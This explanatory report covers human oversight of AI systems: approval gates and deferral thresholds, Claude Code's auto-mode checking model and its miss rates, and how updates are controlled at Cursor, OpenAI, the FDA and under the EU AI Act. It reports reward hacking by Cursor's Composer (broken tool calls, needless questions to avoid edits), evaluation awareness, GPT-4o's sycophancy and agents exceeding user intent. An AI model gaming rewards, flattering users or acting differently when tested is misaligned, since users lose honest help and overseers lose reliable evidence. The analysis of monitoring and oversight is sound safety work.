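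Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify doing so and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the agency's case. The AI Act doesn't go this far. It requires competent overseers with the power to intervene, but a hospital doesn't have to show that its radiologists catch the AI's errors. A trial with planted errors could provide much of that evidence in a few weeks.

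## Choosing which decisions wait for a person

Reviewers who have to approve everything get tired and miss errors, so it matters which decisions reach them. An organisation can hold an action at an approval gate until a person decides, review it afterwards, or not review it at all.

### Sorting actions by risk

Whether a decision should wait for a person depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could undo it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, sorts actions roughly this way in auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files freely, because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the current project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review or reverse the edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, must pass a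 check by a second AI model before they run. If this model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

An agent that sends code to the company's private storage is doing routine work, but if it sends the same code to a public website, the code may never be secret again. The check in auto mode therefore considers the destination as well as the type of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates harms from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a database that customers depend on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

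Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, requiring a person's approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt an agent about once every 125 actions. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo. A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. If an agent puts the wrong price on a website, correcting it an hour later doesn't recover the money lost on that hour's orders.

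### The deferral rule

Deferral means passing a case from the system to a person by a rule set in advance. A simple rule compares the cost of a review with the loss it would prevent. Let $c$ be the chance that the system is right and $L$ the loss if it is wrong. Without a review, the expected loss is $(1-c)L$. If a review costs $r$ and the reviewer corrects an error with probability $q$, the expected cost with a review is

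$$r + (1-c)(1-q)L$$

This is lower than $(1-c)L$ when

$$(1-c)\,q\,L > r$$

so a case should go to a person whenever $c$ is below $1 - r/(qL)$.

Suppose a company's AI pays invoices. A wrong payment costs $2,000 on average, a review takes $10 of somebody's time, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see. The threshold is $1 - 10/1{,}200$, or about 99.2%. If the AI's confidence in an invoice is 98%, a review saves $24 on average and costs $10, so the invoice goes to a person. At 99.5%, a review would save only $6, so the AI pays the invoice without a review.

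The threshold depends heavily on the loss, as the table shows for a $10 review. The last column is for reviewers who correct only 5% of errors.

| Loss from an error | Review below this confidence if $q$ = 60% | Review below this confidence if $q$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 17% | never |
| $2,000 | 99.2% | 90% |
| $200,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

When a mistake would lose $200,000, even a poor reviewer is worth paying for, but the review doesn't make the action safe. If the AI is 99% sure, the expected loss is $2,000 per action, and a reviewer who corrects 5% of errors reduces it only to $1,900. A company can use the rule to decide whether a review is worth its cost, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Sometimes the company should forbid the action. Auto mode has a list of such actions, including sending secrets to an outside address. The checking model should never approve these,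 so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they wrongly reject 1% of good payments and each rejection costs $500, including late fees, the threshold falls from 99.2% to about 98.8%.

A similar calculation helps a company choose between a gate and a later review. Both take the reviewer's time, but a later review can recover only a share $v$ of the loss, while a gate makes the action wait, at a cost $w$. The gate is better when

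$$(1-c)\,q\,(1-v)\,L > w$$

If the bank can usually recover 90% of a wrong payment, the gate's advantage on an invoice at 98% confidence is $2.40. When a delay would cost more than that, the company should pay first and check afterwards. If an agent deletes files that have no backup, $v$ is zero and a later review recovers nothing.

### Overconfident systems and overloaded reviewers

The deferral rule should use the actual chance that the system is right, but usually only the system's own estimate is available. Suppose the invoice AI reports 99.5% confidence on each of 1,000 invoices but is right on only 97% of them. Its 30 wrong payments cost $60,000. Reviewing all 1,000 invoices would have cost $10,000 in staff time and corrected 18 of the errors, saving $36,000. Under the rule, none of these invoices go to reviewers because the reported confidence is too high.

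The company also won't discover this from its reviews, because reviewers see only the cases the AI was unsure about. It has to check a random sample of the payments that went through without review. To be 95% confident that the error rate among these payments is below the 0.8% the rule allows, it would need to check about 360 and find no errors. An update can make the AI more or less overconfident, so a sample from the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

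Overloading reviewers causes a different problem by lowering $q$. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

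The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an employee would about a deleted database. But if the invoice reviewers got equally careless, their threshold would fall from 97.1% early in the day to 90% later on, and the rule would send them fewer cases as they got worse. This may help if a shorter queue lets them concentrate again. It could also lead a company to accept bad reviewing as a given and stop paying for reviews. If the AI is 95% sure on each of 1,000 invoices and $q$ is 5%, each review would save $5 and cost $10, so the rule recommends no review and the company loses $100,000. If $q$ returned to 60%, reviewing them all would cost $10,000 and save $60,000. Hiring a second reviewer would be a much better response than lowering the threshold.

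If the company can't hire another reviewer, it should rank the cases by $(1-c)qL$ and review the highest first. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each invoice can check 48 in a day. If 200 qualify, the 49th might be worth $30 to review. Reviewing any invoice that day then effectively costs $30, because it takes the place of another, and the threshold drops to 97.5%. Reviewing only 48 is less safe than reviewing all 200 at ten minutes each, but safer than spending about two and a half minutes on each if the reviewer needs ten to find an error.

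### How people approve the work of coding agents

Anthropic has published data on how programmers respond to approval gates in coding agents. By default, Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. In 2026 users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely, which suggests that many users found the requests more annoying than useful.

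People are much more critical of plans. When Claude Code proposed a plan before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole job in ordinary language, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. Some of the rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, though. The agent also may not follow the plan, so approving it can't replace requiring approval before a dangerous command.

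In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscriptions. In the experiment with paid testers, the checking model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Having tired people review the commands that passed the automatic check would therefore have added very little.

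Anthropic was testing its own product, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest kind to recognise. The company's earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The checking model let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the checking model because it worried that they could persuade the model to make a bad decision.

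The same test shows why the gate can't simply be stricter. A fast first check missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. In a session with 500 checked actions, the first check alone would cause about 42 needless interruptions, while the two together would cause about 2.

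Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. I give the experiment more weight than this comparison.

 For important infrastructure, Anthropic itself still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

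### Do fewer approvals weaken control?

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it work without approving each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

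Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that laws requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, reporting that experienced users give the AI more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The interruptions are weak evidence that users watch carefully. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. New users start with a setting that requires them to approve everything, so some of the change may only come from people finding the option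 to turn it off.

Having people approve fewer decisions can improve control if they spend the time saved on the riskier ones. Suppose an agent submits 100 decisions a day for approval. Twenty are risky, with a 10% chance of error each, and the other 80 have a 1% chance each, which makes an average of 2.8 errors a day. A reviewer who sees all 100 is rushed and catches 20% of the errors, or 0.56 a day. If she sees only the risky 20 and catches 60% of their errors, she stops 1.2 a day, more than twice as many.

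That result depends on how the requests are sorted. If the 2.8 errors were spread evenly over the 100 requests, the 20 she checks would contain 0.56 errors and she would catch only 0.34. A company that reduces approvals without knowing where its errors are may weaken its control while its reviewers feel more effective. It can test for this by planting errors among the reviewed and unreviewed actions.

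Monitoring an agent also can't replace a person's prior approval when an action is irreversible, and it gets harder as agents work for longer without stopping. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025.

The agent can share the work of oversight by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. But because the agent decides when to defer, this approach has the same weakness as any rule based on the system's own confidence. For example, an agent that is wrongly sure a database is a test copy won't ask before deleting it.

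Long tasks still depend on people. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, and an intervention could be a useful hint as well as the correction of a mistake. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises a later update, in which agents completed 35% of tasks of this length without help in October, up from 13% in March. Researchers changed what they delegated between those months, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

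The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. In the deferral rule, $c$ is much lower for the second kind of work, so a company that uses the same gates for both will ask for too many approvals in monitoring or too few in writing that code.

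People also have more agents to follow. At their average daily peak, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four running at once. This is less common outside such companies, but Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that over 10% of users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, managed three or more at once at some point each week. Someone who switches to an agent that has been working for hours needs to know what it has done before judging its next proposed action. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about people taking over from any AI that has reached the limit of its competence. A good approval request would therefore include the relevant history, and $r$ should include the time to read it.

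### Fixed limits at the Danish Business Authority

Restricting what the system can do also reduces the number of decisions that need a person. Factories have long done this with robots. A robot arm works inside a marked area that people stay out of, so nobody has to predict its every movement to be safe. Engineers call this area the robot's work envelope.

*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) is a study of how the Danish Business Authority, which runs Denmark's company register, applied the same idea to AI. The authority wanted the accuracy of models such as neural networks, but as a government agency it also had to be able to justify its actions. Choosing only models that people can read would have meant giving up some accuracy, so it instead put limits around models it couldn't explain. It set boundaries on where each model could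 operate, chose the training data carefully, and controlled which inputs the model received and what happened to its outputs.

Suppose such an agency uses a neural network to check whether a company has signed its registration form. The network's purpose is limited to checking whether a signature is present, not whether it is genuine. Its inputs are limited by a simple filter that accepts scans of this one form and sends anything else, such as a photograph or a letter, to a caseworker. Its outputs are limited to "signed", "unsigned" and "unsure", and only "signed" takes effect without a caseworker. The worst outcome is that an unsigned form enters the register, which everyone can see even though nobody can explain how the network recognises a signature.

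That makes the deferral rule much easier to apply, because the limits put a ceiling on $L$. The limits also stay in place after updates, since retraining changes the network's weights but not the filter or the list of permitted answers. They can't ensure that the network's answers are correct, though. A new version could start mistaking company stamps for signatures and get ordinary forms wrong, so the agency still needs to check a sample of those forms.

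Asatiani and colleagues call the authority's approach successful, and it counters the claim that an organisation must either explain a model or not use it. But the study is exploratory and covers one organisation, so it is better evidence that the approach is workable than of how many errors the limits prevent. The people involved matter as much as the software, because somebody has to notice when the forms change or when a colleague starts using the network's answers for an unapproved purpose, and then redraw the limits.

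The approach suits narrow tasks best. A coding agent is useful largely because it can run almost any command, so tightly limiting its outputs would make it much less useful. The nearest equivalent is a sandbox, a closed environment that the agent can't act outside. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

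### Experts and models that learn from each other

Gates and limits divide the work between people and AI, but they don't help either improve. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" or "reject" may never learn whether she was right, and the model may never receive her reasons for disagreeing. In reciprocal human-machine learning, an expert and a model assess the same cases, exchange feedback and both adjust their approach before the next round.

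*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* describes Fusion, a system that Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues built to support this. They developed it in two case studies in which security experts classified messages from online forums, one about drug trafficking and one about hacker attacks. Suppose the model marks a message offering "fresh snow" as harmless. The expert corrects it and points to "snow" as slang for cocaine, and the model adjusts. In the next round, the model flags a message because of a word she doesn't know. She looks at other messages that use the word, decides it is a new name for a drug, and changes how she classifies such messages. Drug dealers and hackers keep changing their vocabulary, so an expert who stopped learning would soon be a poor check on the model.

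Te'eni and colleagues then ran two experiments that tracked how both the people and the model learned. The earlier paper on Fusion, *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that experts clearly improved the model's classifications over time. In *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues later used the method to look for professional hackers and found that the collaboration helped detect threats more accurately.

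These results are promising, but the field is small, and most of the work comes from the same group of researchers and covers one kind of task. Classifying messages suits the method unusually well, because an expert can read a message in seconds and explain her decision by pointing to a word. An agent's six hours of work on a program would be much harder to discuss this way, and each round would take far longer.

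Showing that the expert has learned is also harder than showing that the model has. If she agrees with the model more often after several rounds, she may have learned from it, she may have started to defer to it, or they may have taught each other the same mistake. To find out, the organisation could keep back 100 messages that other specialists have labelled and have her classify them without seeing the model's answers. If her agreement with the model during normal work rises from 80% to 95% but she still gets only 85 of the 100 messages right, she is probably trusting the model more without becoming a better check on it.

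## Controlling updates to a system that keeps learning

A reviewer can spend weeks learning where an AI system makes mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge outdated overnight. Controlling such a system therefore includes deciding which changes the developer may make, what tests a new version must pass before release, and how to restore the previous version if the new one is worse. Cursor, whose code editor includes AI models that write software, has one of the fastest documented update cycles.

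### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained a model on live users with Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company turned each accepted or rejected suggestion into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

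$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the gain came from bad suggestions they no longer had to reject.

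*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's agent that edits files and runs commands. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and other programs turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the weights. Cursor tests the updated model and releases it if the scores show no significant drop. One round takes about five hours, so the company can release several checkpoints in a day.

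One of the tests is CursorBench, which Jain describes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* as a set of tasks from the engineering team's own sessions. These tasks are more realistic than most public benchmarks, but they are still simulations. Federico Cassano, who led research for the later model Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects that a training environment is fake and behaves differently there. So the evaluation awareness described earlier may affect Composer 2's test scores too.

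The speed is part of the training method. Both systems adjust the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$, and for Tab, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$, and $R(a)$ is the reward for it. Training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average $\mathbb{E}$ has to be taken over the current model's actions, but after an update the company has records only of the previous model's actions. It gets new records by releasing the new version. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor had to test each checkpoint for two weeks, it would therefore have to give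 up much of this method.

Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't report the starting rates or the number of users. If users had been keeping 80% of edits and the increase is relative, they would now keep about 82%. The figures also measure satisfaction more directly than quality, since an edit with a security flaw can stay in the code for years because nobody notices the flaw.

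### Two behaviours Cursor didn't want

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a fixed format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so training discouraged Composer's other failures but not broken calls. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as bad outcomes. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed the problem.

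The other behaviour, which looked more like good manners, was putting off risky edits by asking the user questions. Composer learned to do this because part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. If the user would keep the edit 40% of the time, making it earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question is the better choice. Asking is sensible when the request is unclear, but these rewards also favour it when the request is clear and the task is just hard.

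Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, so a single question was little evidence of a fault. The company caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a rate that would have fallen steeply if training had continued. It then changed the reward to stabilise the rate. This monitoring worked without an explanation of the model's internal computation, though it helped that the engineers understood their reward formula.

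Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will complain. They compare each attempted trick to a bug report. The comparison is fair for faults that users notice and dislike, but it doesn't cover hidden security flaws or behaviour that users enjoy but that harms them.

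### A hundred checkpoints in three weeks

If outside researchers take three weeks to study one Composer checkpoint, Cursor could release about 100 newer ones before they finish. This assumes one release every five hours, the fastest rate Cursor gives. The real number may be lower, because releases may be slower and some rounds may fail the tests.

Even small updates could add up over that time. If each one changed the model's behaviour in a random 0.5% of situations, the share that had changed at least once after 100 updates would be

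$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

The 0.5% figure is invented, and real updates probably affect the same situations repeatedly. Even so, a precise result, such as "the agent deletes the wrong file in 1.2% of tasks", would describe a version that nobody uses any more.

Findings about things the updates don't change should last longer. If the researchers found that the agent could read passwords stored on a user's computer, it still can, unless somebody has changed its permissions. Findings about incentives may last too. As long as the agent isn't penalized for asking questions, training will keep pushing it to ask them, whatever its current weights are. A weakness from pretraining may also persist, because five hours of feedback on code probably won't remove it, but the researchers would have to check.

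Researchers could run a short version of their study on the newest checkpoint to see whether it fails in the same way as the first. If it does, the checkpoints in between probably do too. The researchers need access to both, so Cursor would have to keep the old weights, or at least agree to keep the version under study. Schmid (2026) reports in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that Composer 2 also learned from live use, so the problem affects more than one model.

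### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Live feedback can also mislead a company that updates its model only every few months. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. This is usually called sycophancy. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

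OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the fault to several changes made together. OpenAI had tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, partly by adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

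Each change had looked beneficial individually, and a small invented example shows how that can happen. Say the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on users' ratings, the total reward is

$$(1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{users}}$$

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
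|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight would pass separate tests, because honesty would still earn more reward, but together they would make flattery earn more. The combined model therefore needs its own test, which OpenAI ran before the release.

Those tests generally looked good, including the ones on behaviour. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and it had research projects on related problems. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and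 the favourable test results, and it released the update.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and a flattering model does well on that measure. Testing the update on more users would mostly have made OpenAI more certain that people liked it. OpenAI could instead have asked users a week later whether the advice had been good, or tested how often the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

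The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm without new weights. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

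OpenAI then promised to change its release rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if nobody had measured them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and describe the known limitations of small updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

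Giving expert testers more say is probably the most useful of these rules, since they came closest to seeing the fault. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers find something slightly off in a model that turns out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, managers will soon overrule them again. A five-hour cycle also doesn't leave time for long conversations with each version.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Written rules like these control an update only if somebody tests each new version against them.

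### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a company that sells an AI medical device can't simply retrain it every five hours, because a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This protects patients from bad updates but also delays good ones. The FDA first proposed a way round this in 2019, with models that improve with new data in mind. But in late 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning that they could not adapt during use.

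A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes to a medical device in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what one should contain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the current version of the guidance, from August 2025, which keeps the same decision flowchart and a set of example scenarios. Plans are optional, and a company can instead apply for each change separately.

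The plan begins by listing the permitted changes. A manufacturer might want to retrain its model on more patients, accept images from additional cameras, or improve accuracy for a group that the original data barely covered. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also wants to know how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

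For each change, the company then sets out where new data will come from, how it will retrain the model, what the new version must achieve, and how users will learn about the update. Engineers must keep the test data out of training. They compare the new version with both the last one and the original. If the new version fails and they can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, they must record the result and not release the change.

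In the last part, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how its tests address the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they would do together. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows why the combined effect deserves separate attention.

### Retraining a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under its plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, while sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

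The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. The engineers run both versions on 1,000 recorded emergencies. The new one misses 30 that the original caught and catches 25 that the original missed, so its sensitivity is 0.5 points lower. If $b$ is the 30 and $c$ is the 25, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

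or −2.0 to +1.0 points. Even the worst plausible result is within the margin, so the new version passes on sensitivity. With only 100 emergencies and the same rates, the interval would run from about −5.1 to +4.1 points, and the version would fail. The company has to show that the update is safe enough, and a small test can't show that.

The comparison with the original also matters because it keeps sensitivity from dropping much below 87%. If the company could instead compare each version with the one before, sensitivity could fall by nearly 3 points with every update. After ten updates it might be close to 60%, even though every version had passed.

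If the retrained software passes, the company updates the label, tells users and releases it without a new application. In another version of the example, the engineers find that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the company needs a new authorisation before it can advertise the ability. A company also needs a new authorisation if it makes a permitted change by a method that differs from its plan. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer has to define the correct answers by a different standard than the one in its plan, so it must apply again.

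These plans allow frequent updates without giving up independent review. They work because a heart monitor has a narrow task and its manufacturer can define improvement in advance. Writing such a plan for a general chatbot would be much harder. OpenAI could have listed "use more user feedback" as a permitted change, but the plan would have caught the GPT-4o fault only if someone had thought to include a limit on sycophancy. The FDA will consider automatic updates, but it advises companies to set boundaries on them and discuss them with the agency early.

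### Planned changes in EU law

The EU AI Act uses the same basic idea. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale and again after any substantial modification. But Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

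Recital 128, part of the EU AI Act's introductory text, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". By contrast, a new purpose, or a change of software architecture that may affect compliance, makes the system legally a new one. The law is less clear about systems that engineers retrain by hand every few months. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the ambiguous example of a company that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the past year's applications. The new data are of the same kind, but the software's accuracy for different groups of applicants may change.

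Both sets of rules let a company get approval for a change before making it. The FDA gives far more detail about the tests, and its staff review the plan, while the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems. CERRE points out that a provider can also choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects how much work the provider and its customers must do later. A provider that lists many vague changes might avoid new assessments for years, unless regulators insist that the changes be specific. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this. Medical devices must also meet separate EU rules, and the law firm Hogan Lovells finds it unclear how the requirements for learning systems fit together.

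Even a well-planned change to one system can cause trouble in another that nobody updated. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses software from several companies. One program estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm's sensitivity. The company that makes the first program then releases an update, allowed under its plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

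Suppose the old version put a group of elderly patients at 12% risk and the new one correctly puts them at 8%. If the alarm program uses its sensitive setting only above 10%, these patients now get the less sensitive one. The alarm's maker tested that setting on patients whom the old version had scored below 10%, who may have been younger and recovered differently. An update that improved the risk estimate could therefore cause nurses to learn of an elderly patient's decline later. Neither company's own tests would reveal this. The hospital would have to test the programs together, so it would need to know when either one changes.

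### Records and tests

To control updates, people first have to know which version of the system they are dealing with. If the logs described earlier include the version behind each output, an investigator can tell whether ten complaints concern one faulty version or ten. The developer should also keep each version's system prompt, training data, reward formula and test results. These records can identify what changed, but they can't establish whether the change was an improvement. If 50 hospitals each have their own locally trained model, somebody has to test 50 models, and only one hospital's patient results are available to reveal a fault in each.

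Developers need two sets of tests to find that out. One set stays the same for every version, so they can compare today's checkpoint with last year's. But its scores become less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 100 equally good versions on the same 1,000 tasks, and each version has an 80% chance of solving any task. The luckiest version will probably score about 83%, and a developer who releases it will believe the model has improved. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias.

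Fresh tests drawn from recent use avoid the problem and include new kinds of request. Their difficulty varies, though, so a drop from 80% to 77% may only mean that this month's tasks were harder. Running the old version on the same tasks shows whether they were. Somebody still has to supply the right answers, which can take weeks in medicine. Neither set of tests covers a fault that nobody has thought of. OpenAI had both kinds of evidence for GPT-4o, from its standard tests and its user trial, and both were favourable.

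Tests that compare each version only with the previous one can also miss small losses that add up. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone moves a score of 80% by about 1.3 points, so a developer might reasonably ignore a drop of up to 2 points. A model that lost 0.1 points with every release would always pass, but after 100 releases, or three weeks at Cursor's fastest rate, it would have lost 10 points. To prevent this, a developer can limit cumulative change by also comparing each new version with a fixed reference, as the FDA recommends. But the limit applies only to what the developer measures, and it can block good changes once the reference is out of date, for example because doctors have changed how they treat the disease.

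### Staged release

A staged release gives a new version to a few users before everyone else. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and an update causes a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations. A full release would produce about 100 such answers on the first day. If only 1% of users got the update, it would produce about one, with a 37% chance of producing none. A staged release therefore limits the damage, but the developer may need several days, or a larger group, to see the fault.

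Some harms take even longer to appear. A bug in an agent's code might not cause a failure for months, and a sycophantic chatbot may seem pleasant until the user acts on its advice. The developer also has to learn of the problem, either from user reports or by measuring the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a staged release, and the company still made the wrong decision.

Holding back a version also conflicts with Cursor's method. If each checkpoint spent a day with 1% of users, it would gather only about a hundredth of the usual data, but Jackson and colleagues say training needs large batches because the feedback is so noisy. Cursor could compromise by using new checkpoints only where mistakes are easy to reverse and an older, well-tested version for the rest. It would then learn little about the riskier work, but experiments on customers are hardest to justify there.

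### Rollback

If a bad version gets through anyway, the developer can roll back to an earlier one. Doing so requires a saved checkpoint that still works with the rest of the software, a rule for when to use it, and a person with the authority to decide. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have a rollback plan, although its guidance doesn't require one in every case. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o, and a company that updates its model every five hours could release four or five new versions in that time.

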